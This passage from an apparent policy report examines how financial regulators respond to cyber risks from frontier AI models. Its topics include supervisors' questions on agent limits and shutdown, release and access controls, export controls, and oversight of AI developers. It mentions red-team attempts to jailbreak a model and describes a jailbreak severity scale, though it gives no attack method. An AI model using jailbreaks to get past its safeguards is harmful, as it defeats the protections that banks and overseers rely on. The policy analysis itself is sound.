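US regulators relied on questioning banks directly about their use of advanced AI. By October 2026, three agencies were doing this in writing and in person, at banks of all sizes, according to unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. The agencies were the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. All three declined to comment.

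Many of the questions concern agents that help with cyber defence by finding, ranking and responding to threats. The agencies want to know:

- what limits banks place on agents, and what stops an agent from exceeding its authority
- how banks monitor and approve what agents do, and whether people still take part in key decisions
- whether a bank can trace and audit an agent's decisions afterwards
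- how a bank would shut an autonomous system down

These are good questions because a defensive agent may have to disconnect computers or cancel passwords to stop an intruder, without waiting for a person's approval. If it mistakes the nightly payment run for an attack, it could cause an outage itself.

Shutting an agent down is also complicated, because the bank has to find every copy, cancel the credentials each one holds and deal with any unfinished tasks. It also needs someone to take over the work. If the agent screens 10,000 security alerts a night and the three people on duty can each check 100, they will get through 3% of them. Such a bank could truthfully tell an examiner that it can switch the agent off, but it could not safely leave the agent off for long.

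The agencies also ask whether banks use technology developed in China. The sources did not explain why. The agencies may be concerned that a foreign government could influence how a model behaves or gain access to data that a bank sends to the model's developer. Running an open-weight model on the bank's own computers removes much of the risk to data, but not the risk of influence over the model. Banks may struggle to answer the question, because a software supplier can build a Chinese model into its product without making this obvious to customers.

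It is less clear how older American guidance on model risk applies. Model risk is the danger of making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A bank can check those estimates against what borrowers later do. That definition fits a chatbot poorly, and an agent that disconnects computers even less well. Supervisors can learn more about such an agent from its permissions and records than from an accuracy score, and the October questions concentrate on permissions and records.

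At that point the agencies were still gathering information and were not telling lenders what to do. This fits Bowman's wish for lighter supervision, although she limited it to lower-risk uses. Letting an agent disconnect a payment system is not a lower-risk use, so her principle would allow much stricter treatment of the systems in the October questions.

The Treasury's most visible step was the April meeting at which Bessent and Powell warned bank chiefs about Mythos. The Treasury also co-chairs the G7 Cyber Expert Group with the Bank of England. The group advises banks to map their computer systems as part of replacing encryption that future quantum computers could break, so that they can find where they use it. The Bank of England regards the same mapping as an urgent defence against frontier AI, because banks cannot patch software they do not know they have.

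### Singapore, Australia and South Korea

In April, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, publicly urged financial institutions to strengthen their defences. Insurance Journal reported that MAS was also working with the national cyber agency to protect operators of critical infrastructure, including banks. The cyber agency published an advisory on 15 April that described similar risks without naming Mythos. MAS issued general guidelines in October.

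The October guidelines on the responsible use of AI from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) let institutions adopt different approaches in proportion to their risk profiles, according to Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026). MAS guidelines are not normally legally binding, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risk. Much like Britain, Singapore sets written expectations and lets firms decide how to meet them.

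Proportionality makes sense when the risk comes from a firm's own use of AI. A small insurer with one chatbot does not need the same controls as a bank whose AI agents approve loans. Proportionality works less well for attacks, because a firm's exposure to them depends on the software it runs and how attractive it is to criminals, so an insurer that uses no AI can still be an easy target.

Australia's response in April mainly restated existing duties. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission said it expected licensed financial firms to be "on the front foot every day" with their safeguards. It was following developments with other regulators and the industry, and said the prudential regulator was taking a similar approach. In South Korea, a special committee on security discussed proposals that included an AI-based system for real-time defence. The committee's chairman, Lee Won-tae,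 said that AI, not humans, now held the initiative in hacking. He wanted the country to adapt all its existing security policies to the pace of technology.

### The Five Eyes statement and the FSB's practices

On 22 June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, warned organisations in every industry that frontier AI would transform attack and defence within "months, not years". They recommended five immediate steps, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy:

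- cut access and outside connections to what is necessary
- install security updates faster
- treat unsupported old technology as a strategic liability
- tighten control over who can reach critical systems
- rehearse for incidents on the assumption that one will happen

Banks had heard most of this from their own supervisors. The statement may matter more to their suppliers, who do not answer to a bank supervisor but may listen to a national cyber agency. Because five governments gave the same advice, a software company with customers in all five countries can make one set of changes.

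The FSB has tried to agree something similar for financial authorities. In June it began consulting on 12 sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI. According to the Bank of England, parts of these are relevant to the cyber risk from frontier models. Bailey, who chairs the FSB, wrote to the G20 in August that the risks from frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

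Common practices could spare an international bank from answering the same question differently in ten countries. But the FSB cannot impose them, so their effect depends on whether national supervisors use them in their own examinations. They also mainly cover how firms adopt AI, so they may help less when a criminal uses a model to attack a bank through ordinary software.

### How the approaches compare

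The table sets the main responses beside the ECB's letter.

| Place | Instrument | Legal force | Addressees | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area | ECB letter | Call for plans, backed by existing duties under DORA | The 110 largest banks | Sent 7 July 2026; plans due 31 October |
| Britain | Joint statement | Reinforces existing rules; adds no expectations | Regulated firms and market infrastructure | 15 May 2026; no deadline |
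| Britain | Draft cyber guidance | No new rules, but regulators intend to use it in enforcing existing ones | Banks, insurers, market infrastructure and some other firms | Comments until 26 February 2027 |
| Britain | Effective practices on AI | Non-binding | Financial firms | 19 November 2026; not open for consultation |
| United States | Written and spoken questions from supervisors | Information-gathering, with no instructions yet | Banks of all sizes | Reported 13 October 2026 |
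| Singapore | Guidelines on responsible AI use | Normally not legally binding; firms may vary their approach with risk | Financial institutions | Reported 7 October 2026 |
| Australia | Public statement by the securities regulator | Restates what the regulator expects of licence holders | Licensed financial firms | April 2026 |

The ECB's letter also relies on existing law, so it stands out more for its deadline than for its legal force. Britain's draft guidance covers many insurers and other firms that the ECB's letter does not. The American questions cover banks' own use of agents in the most detail, while the ECB did not ask banks to describe that use in their plans.

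### Will weak firms change?

Good banks tend to act on guidance, but it may not persuade a bank that has put off replacing its old systems for ten years because the work is expensive and nothing has gone wrong yet. The May statement acknowledges that it reinforces existing messages, so such a bank has already received this advice. Without a deadline, it can easily postpone the work for another budget year.

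Supporters of guidance can reply that binding rules have not solved the problem either. DORA had applied for almost two years when the ECB reported deficiencies at 92% of the lenders in its annual review. If nobody checks, a bank can break a rule as easily as it can ignore advice. On this evidence, the choice between rules and guidance may matter less than how often examiners return and what they do when a bank has not fixed the problems they found.

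That makes Braddick's promise of greater supervisory weight more important than the wording of the British guidance. If it means more examinations and more orders to weak firms, the light approach could be fairly demanding in practice. The threat of personal liability gives managers a good reason to act, but it is less reliable because the authorities usually apply it after an incident, when any damage to other banks has already happened.

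A small regional lender with two security specialists may agree with all of the guidance and still be unable to patch vulnerabilities within hours, and more pressure would not give it more staff. For small firms like this, the Bank's suggestion of shared defences looks better than either guidance or a deadline, provided somebody pays for the defences and they do not become another single point of failure.

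### Private answers and common tests

Private conversations can give a supervisor a detailed picture of one bank, but outsiders can't use them to compare banks, and even the supervisor may find it difficult. Suppose American examiners ask twenty banks whether they can shut down their agents, and all twenty say yes. That answer could come from a bank that did it last month in four minutes, one that has a written procedure it has never tried, or one that is relying on its software supplier to do it.

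The agencies could fix much of this without writing a rule by asking every bank the same few numerical questions, such as how many minutes its last shutdown test took and how many critical flaws have gone unpatched for more than a week. They could then publish the range of answers without naming any bank. Each bank could see whether it was unusually slow, and the published figures would give attackers little they could use. The extra work would be modest for banks that already collect the figures, and the other banks would discover a gap in what they measure.

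The ECB is ahead in assessing banks' readiness because the banks it supervises all wrote about the same six areas. But until it publishes its findings, outsiders know little more about the readiness of an individual bank in Frankfurt than about one in New York.

Britain may produce better evidence through testing. The Bank of England will include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, and is preparing a separate exercise on how authorities would coordinate during several cyber incidents at once, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank had written in July that such work should put more weight on disruption that hits many firms together or spreads through shared technology. Giving firms the same scenario lets the Bank compare their responses. It could reveal, for instance, that six banks all plan to call the same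 recovery company on the first morning, which might never emerge from separate meetings even if each bank were candid.

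## Control over release and access

Deadlines and guidance for banks deal with models already in use. Officials have also argued about the earlier decisions of whether to release a model and who gets it first. Some want governments to make sure the release is safe, because banks can't patch and test fast enough once attackers have the model. Others want banks and software makers everywhere to get the model early, so that they can find flaws in their own systems before criminals do.

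### Andrew Bailey's appeal to governments

Bailey has argued for safe release as chair of the FSB. In the spring he asked Anthropic to explain Mythos Preview to the FSB's members, and the company agreed, according to FStech's *Anthropic to brief financial watchdog on AI cyber risks*, which relied on a Financial Times report. Both organisations declined to comment, so it is unclear what, if anything, the members learned.

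Bailey had to ask because the FSB has no right to information from an AI developer. The FSB was also an awkward audience because its members include China. An account of Mythos detailed enough to help a bank supervisor could also help a foreign intelligence service.

On 31 August the FSB published a letter from Bailey to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. He wrote that many governments lack procedures for overseeing frontier models from development to everyday use (reported by Fitzgerald), and asked governments to support safe and responsible release as a priority (FSB, 2026). He also told firms to prepare for more flaws and faster patching, and warned that faster patching could itself cause trouble if testing and recovery did not adapt safely (Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns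 G20*).

That caution helps explain why a governor who dislikes "edicts" for banks wants more control over releases. If banks can only defend themselves by hurrying, and hurrying causes outages, it is safest to give them more time before a release. An extra week at that stage helps every bank at once, including small ones and their suppliers.

In *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*, PYMNTS interprets the letter as a call for developers to have adequate testing, security and release procedures before a powerful model is widely available. The FSB's summary of Bailey's request (2026) is vaguer. It refers only to "appropriate steps" by authorities, without specifying which authority should take them or whether that authority could refuse a release.

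The FSB says it is looking at what it can do "within its mandate and expertise". As a coordinator of financial authorities, it can advise on how banks adopt AI, and it has published the responses to a consultation on that subject (FSB, 2026). Bailey can also urge firms to prepare to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", as Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports he did in the letter. The FSB can't test a model or delay its release, but the governments of the finance ministers who received the letter might be able to.

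### Government testing before release

The closest thing to a release protocol in the United States is an executive order of 2 June 2026. It provides for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before a model's release, focused on advanced hacking abilities and other national security concerns, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The order expressly creates no requirement for a licence or other permission, and it left officials to develop criteria for which models to cover.

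Two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute, do much of the technical work. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, its staff, the US government, the British institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Three days after the release, the US government restricted the model because of a much narrower trick.

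Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak must be before anyone should act on it, and the industry had no agreed scale. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company describes a draft scale that it is preparing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with existing tools
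- how many kinds of attack it unlocks
- how little work an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it

Anthropic promises to start countermeasures for the most severe cases as soon as it has confirmed their severity. One of its examples is a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate banking systems. Supervisors would probably be among the first to know about such an attack, but Anthropic lists no financial authority among its partners on the severity scale.

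The Treasury has some role in the American arrangements. Anthropic lists it among the departments the company worked with while the government was preparing the June order, but doesn't list the Federal Reserve or any other bank supervisor. Anthropic has since promised early access to new models for "designated government partners", who may run their own tests. If the Treasury is one of them, it could ask the testers to try the file-transfer and payment software that many banks share. Otherwise, bank supervisors will depend on others to pass on the results.

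### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, have experts evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

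The Commission does not approve models in advance, so these powers mostly help after a release. But a developer that expects an investigation has a reason to test carefully beforehand. The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

Under the Act, financial supervisors check certain high-risk AI systems that banks use, such as those that assess whether a customer can repay a loan. The Commission is responsible for general-purpose models, and neither the ECB nor the European Banking Authority can order it to investigate one. They can tell the Commission what they know about banks, which may be useful if it has to judge whether a model threatens the wider economy.

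The ESRB suggests that interpreting and enforcing the Act could address some of the ESRB's concerns about frontier models. This seems more likely to help with safety than with access. The Commission can take a dangerous model off the European market, but the Act doesn't empower it to make an American developer sell a model to European banks. Heavy regulatory demands in Europe might even lead a developer to delay releasing its models there.

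### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

AI developers have also made promises. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment.

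Evaluators who work inside a company could learn about a model's new ability weeks before the company publishes a system card. The reported pledge does not give financial authorities a place among these evaluators or a right to their findings. The companies could include someone who understands payment systems, but they haven't promised to.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

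Banks have long had similar controls, auditors and board committees. But a bank also has a supervisor who can read the auditor's work, question the committee and order changes. In Britain and the EU, a bank's auditor must report certain serious problems to the supervisor. The accord's reported terms contain no equivalent and no role for a financial authority.

### An early-warning system modelled on bank capital rules

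Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows more directly from bank regulation. Under the Basel III rules, which regulators agreed on after the 2008 financial crisis, banks hold more capital when they take more risk, and the largest banks hold extra capital because their failure would hurt others. Mehta proposes a similar system for frontier models, starting with those that developers use inside their own companies, because these are often the most capable and few rules apply to them. The system could later cover released models.

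He wants company staff, hired testers and outside researchers to report dangerous abilities, thefts and control failures to a government clearinghouse, which would pass each report to a group of defenders with a prepared response. He argues that a discovery at one company may currently lead to no action at the others, even though a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on its rivals' models.

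Mehta would also set the safeguards for each model according to three measures. The first is "effective compute-at-risk", a rough estimate of how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

Effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training, A is how independently the model can act, and R is how much it can reach. A and R are each scored from 0 to 1 relative to the industry's frontier. For example, a model with 100 units of computing power and an A of 0.8 scores 4 if a few researchers use it on an isolated network and R is 0.05. If the company connects the same model to many of its systems and R rises to 0.5, it scores 40. The company would then have to adopt stronger safeguards, such as more isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment or an independent audit.

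The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to break the model, weighted by their independence and access. Mehta suggests an access weight of 1.0 for testers with full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only type in requests. If company staff have an independence weight of 0.3 and outsiders have a weight of 1, a thousand hours by staff with full access counts as 300 hours, and a thousand by outsiders who can only type in requests counts as 200. A company would therefore score higher if it gave outsiders better access.

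The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Mehta would also tighten requirements when abilities across the industry are advancing quickly, much as regulators can ask banks for extra capital during a lending boom.

The comparison with banks is weakest on how buffers work. Capital absorbs losses even from causes nobody foresaw, whereas a thousand hours of testing gives no protection against a flaw the testers missed. Isolation is closer to capital, because it limits damage even from an unexpected fault. The scores for independence and reach also depend heavily on judgement, although Mehta points out that banks' risk weights are estimates too.

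Mehta borrows from financial regulators but gives them no role in the main design. In the American version, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would receive the reports and CAISI would do the technical work. The groups of defenders would deal with hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Banks would presumably hear about a new danger through the group that deals with hacking. Neither agency can currently force developers to report, so Mehta proposes a voluntary trial first.

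### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

If a government delays a model's release for 30 days, banks will be just as exposed at the end unless defenders use the model to look for flaws in the meantime. Restricted access, the release of a model to selected organisations only, is supposed to solve this by giving defenders a head start.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme for Mythos Preview, in April. The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks* gives 12 partners and a total of 40 organisations with access, while Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives roughly 50 initial partners. The total of 40 may leave out the launch partners, since Portfolio's *Kiszivárogtak a részletek a veszélyes AI-modellről* (2026), which draws on Reuters, counts about 40 organisations in addition to them.

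By 21 April, Anthropic had publicly confirmed the participation of only one bank, JPMorgan Chase. According to Portfolio, Bank of America had also been a member from the start. Several other American banks had said they had access.

Banks elsewhere had to wait for access. On 16 April, Pip White, Anthropic's head for Britain, Ireland and northern Europe, said British banks would get the model within about a week (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* (2026)). Five days later, Reuters reported that British and other European banks might get it within days or weeks. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said the same day that every institution should have access, for fair competition and to prevent misuse.

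Euro-area banks still had no access on 13 May. Talks between Brussels and Anthropic had stalled, and BNP Paribas was working with the French developer Mistral on a European alternative, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*.

OpenAI announced its own programme, Daybreak, around that time. Altman said he wanted to help companies "continuously secure themselves", according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Plans Cybersecurity Tool for Banks Cut off From Mythos* (2026). The ESRB says both programmes are open to selected technology firms, security companies, financial institutions and governments, but that neither developer initially admitted anyone from the EU.

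On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, provided each met its security requirements. The countries include France and Germany, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic chose many of the new partners because other organisations rely on their software, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

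Choosing partners this way helps banks that are not members. If the maker of an operating system finds a flaw and issues a patch, every bank that installs it benefits. But no outside partner will check the programs a bank has written for itself, or notice that the bank has connected two safe products in an unsafe way. To find those problems, a bank needs a capable model of its own or a contractor who has one.

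### The export controls of June 2026

Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, came out on the same day, 9 June, but only for a small number of Glasswing partners.

Anthropic received an export control order from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals anywhere from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The ESRB described Glasswing as effectively halted, but Anthropic's statement implies that partners could have kept using the older Mythos Preview.

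Amazon researchers had prompted the order by getting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including some that were already public, could do the same. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules*. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in the dispute, but outsiders with access to those models and the report could check its claim.

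Under the order, an American bank with access to a controlled model might have to keep it from engineers in London and from foreign staff in New York. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the rules could also cover internal tools and agents that send data to such a model automatically. To comply, a bank would first have to find all of these tools and agents.

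On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called the government's approach "vibe policymaking" in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026). He argued that the United States had no reliable way to measure the risk, no agreed process for acting on it and no institution built for either task. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be transparent and based on technical facts.

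In June, defenders lost a tool overnight because of a weakness that may have given attackers nothing new. The episode weakens the case for government control as the United States practised it then, but it shows less about government control in general. A regulator with published criteria and a duty to consult banks might have restricted one dangerous function and left the rest of the model running.

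### Who has access now

The table gives the position according to the developers' dated statements and, for GPT-6 Astra, a press report as well.

| Model | Who may use it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Roughly 50 original partners, plus about 150 more that must first meet Anthropic's security requirements | 2 June 2026 |
| Mythos 5 | A set of US organisations; Anthropic was still working with the government to readmit other American and foreign partners | 1 July 2026 |
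| Fable 5 | The general public worldwide, with requests for dangerous hacking help blocked | 1 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Customers, with advanced hacking requests blocked; the full abilities only for a small group of testers | September 2026 |

Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI would limit access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), includes a plan to use Daybreak to widen access and loosen the safeguards on cyber work. The US government had asked OpenAI to restrict an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

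It is unclear whether any euro-area bank has gained access to Mythos 5 since July. Ending the export controls removed one legal obstacle, but Anthropic still chooses its partners and has been coordinating the expansion with the US government.

### The European case for equal access

The ESRB regards unequal access as a source of systemic risk. Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, and Mistral is the only prominent one headquartered in the EU. The ESRB worries that a foreign government could use access as leverage, or permanently restrict exports of these models as governments once restricted encryption.

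Financial damage could begin without an attack. If investors believe that American banks can find and fix their flaws while European banks can't, they may charge European banks more for funding. Customers may also move their business elsewhere. Higher funding costs would leave European banks with less money for security, which would make the investors' fears more reasonable.

Unequal access could also divide the EU. When the early-access programmes expanded, they reached some EU institutions but not every member state. In its warning, the ESRB argues that giving access to only some countries or some kinds of institution would fragment the single market in finance and make it less liquid. A French bank might look safer than an equally well-run Slovak bank only because it had been able to scan its systems with a better model. The ESRB therefore calls for measures to secure "adequate and proportionate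 access" for the EU and all its members.

The argument is persuasive on fairness but less convincing on the size of the risk. The ESRB doesn't compare the security of banks with and without access, and patches from Glasswing partners protect both groups. Poorer countries may have a stronger claim than the EU. According to FStech, IMF officials wrote in May that developing economies could be more exposed because they have weaker defences and limited resources.

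Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's executive board and vice-chair of its supervisory board, did not want banks to wait for this dispute to end. Reuters' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) reported on 13 May that he had told the ECB's supervision newsletter in an interview, "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction." He said the lack of access made acting now even more critical.

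Elderson's position is compatible with the ESRB's, because the ESRB was mostly addressing governments and he was addressing banks. Banks don't need Mythos to make the basic repairs that the ECB later asked for, and they can also look for flaws with weaker models. In Anthropic's tests, even its small Haiku 4.5 model could write the demonstration code in the Amazon report. The flaws in that report were simple, though, so a bank that relied on weaker models would probably miss some flaws that Mythos could find.

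### More defenders, more chances of a leak

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need the most advanced tools for cyber defence. Each organisation it gives access to has employees whose passwords attackers can steal, and perhaps a few who would sell their access.

Suppose the chance that an outsider gets in through any one organisation is 0.1% a year, and the organisations' risks are independent. With 50 organisations, the chance that an outsider gets in through at least one is about 5%. With 200 it is 18%, with 1,000 it is 63%, and with 100,000 it is practically certain. Careful vetting would lower each organisation's risk, but it takes time, and small banks may find it hardest to pass.

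A stolen account is a less serious leak than a stolen model. Partners normally use a model over the internet without receiving a copy, so a developer that notices a stolen account can close it, but nobody can take back a model that thieves have copied from the developer's computers. Admitting more banks mainly raises the risk of stolen accounts, because the risk of a stolen model depends more on the developer's own security, which banks and their supervisors can't improve.

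It is hard for safeguards to block attacks while letting everyone use a model for defence, because the same request can serve either purpose. A bank's security team and an attacker both want to know where the flaws are. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that no developer, as far as it knew, had safeguards strong and precise enough to release Mythos-level hacking abilities widely. A week later it released Fable 5, which blocks many harmless security requests along with the dangerous ones. The classifier it added after the export controls blocks even more. Anyone can use Fable 5, but a bank can't get the underlying model's full hacking abilities from it.

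The advantage of restricting a model also fades with time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, attackers will have comparable tools by about the middle of 2027, however carefully Anthropic chooses its partners. Banks still waiting for access by then will have gone without the model and missed the head start that restricting it provided.

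Admitting suppliers before individual banks would ease the conflict. One shared IT company, like the one that serves Germany's savings banks, could scan software for hundreds of banks with one membership and a few accounts. Payment and settlement systems are another obvious priority. Supervisors are well placed to list which suppliers and systems should come first, but Anthropic chooses Glasswing's members and has worked with the US government on expanding the programme. Neither has announced a formal role for financial authorities in deciding who joins next.

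## Supervising AI developers as suppliers to banks

Financial authorities have little say over who gets a frontier model. But once banks depend on one, the authorities may be able to oversee its developer as a critical third party, as the EU and Britain already do with the largest cloud companies. The House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the British Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

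The case for supervising AI developers as suppliers is that a single bank can't see how many of its competitors depend on the same developer, and has little chance of changing how a large supplier works. An overseer acting for the whole sector could do both. Two outages in autumn 2026 made this argument more pressing. Google Cloud's in October affected several European financial firms for hours, and Microsoft's in November lasted 24 hours, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*.

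### Designation in the EU

Under DORA, the three European Supervisory Authorities jointly decide which technology suppliers are critical. They begin with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then assess suppliers against four criteria in Article 31 of DORA:

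- how badly financial services would suffer if the supplier had a large-scale failure, given the number and size of the firms that use it
- how important those firms are to the financial system
- how far firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace the supplier

When the agencies consider a supplier critical, they notify it and give it six weeks to object. They then publish the final list of critical suppliers and update it every year. A supplier not on the list can apply to join it, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. A designated supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within a year to keep its financial customers.

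One of the three agencies leads the oversight of each supplier. Joint teams from the agencies and national authorities carry out the examinations.

### Designation in Britain

In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties, generally on a recommendation from the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury must first conclude that failure or disruption of a supplier's services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it (HM Treasury, 2024). It considers how much firms' essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them.

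The supplier can make formal representations. The Treasury then has three months to decide whether to designate it, and tells the supplier which of its services are "material", according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. More detailed rules apply to those services. The Treasury makes the designation official through regulations, and the three regulators periodically review whether the supplier should remain designated.

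The British rules took effect in January 2025 but apply to a supplier only once it has been designated, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) points out. The first designations came in July 2026, so the rules applied to no suppliers for the first 18 months.

### What the authorities can then do

| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The lead agency can demand documents and explanations | Regulators can demand information and have an outside expert report on the supplier; the supplier also assesses itself regularly |
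| Inspections | On site in the EU; elsewhere only if the supplier agrees and the host country doesn't object | Regulators can appoint investigators |
| Testing | The lead agency assesses how the supplier tests its systems | The supplier must test whether it can keep its most important services running through severe disruption |
| Incidents | The lead agency checks how quickly the supplier detects serious incidents and tells its customers | The supplier must report serious incidents to the regulators and to affected firms |
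| Penalties | Daily payments for refusing to cooperate; as a last resort, authorities can make firms suspend or end their use of the service | Public censure; as a last resort, limits or a ban on supplying financial firms |

The lead agency in the EU can recommend changes but can't order them. A supplier has 60 days to say it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. The daily penalties apply if it withholds information, blocks an inspection or fails to report on what it has done. They can reach 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover and run for up to six months. A developer with $36.5 billion in annual revenue, or $100 million a day, could therefore owe up to $1 million a day and about $180 million in total. That is roughly 0.5% of a year's revenue, a loss the developer could easily survive.

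The harshest penalty in both places is to bar banks from using the supplier. If a hundred banks screen their payments with one developer's model, a ban would cause the disruption that oversight is supposed to prevent. The threat therefore becomes less credible as banks become more dependent on the supplier, and authorities will mostly have to rely on persuasion, publicity and the supplier's wish to keep its customers.

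### What American examiners can look at

In the United States, federal bank supervisors can oversee a supplier's work for a bank without first designating the supplier. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, they can regulate and examine certain services that a bank hires another company to perform, as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. The services include bookkeeping, accounting, statistical work and "similar functions". The bank must notify its supervisor within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first.

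A model that screens a bank's transactions for fraud probably fits that description, but a chatbot that helps the bank's lawyers draft letters may not. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC already examine some large technology suppliers jointly and can share the results with the banks that use those suppliers. A 2022 rule requires suppliers to tell affected banks as soon as possible about a security incident that is likely to disrupt services for four hours or more.

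American supervisors could therefore examine a developer's service to one bank without first showing that the whole system depends on it, but it is less clear that they want to. The three agencies addressed their October 2026 questions to banks. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, federal banking agencies spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee complained that recent policies had made it harder for examiners to criticise banks, and asked regulators to scrap those policies because of the growing risk from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

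### Who is on the lists

The European agencies designated 19 companies as critical ICT providers in November 2025. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* (2025). As of 2 December 2026, the list still included no company that mainly develops AI, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, CNA reported.

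Britain's first designations, which took effect on 13 July 2026, cover units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle that supply cloud services, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. No specialist AI developer is on that list either. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models, so parts of three frontier developers are already formally under financial oversight. In Britain, that oversight covers only a supplier's systemic services to the financial sector. If Google Cloud's systemic services turn out to be storage and computing power, regulators would have no particular reason to examine Google's Gemini models, even though banks can buy both from the same company.

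Officials expect specialist developers to join the European list. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne, a director at Ireland's central bank, expected an AI firm on the list "sooner rather than later". Britain has also promised more designations, but City minister Rachel Blake told the Treasury Committee that only a small number of suppliers would qualify (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2026).

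### Developers that banks reach through a cloud company

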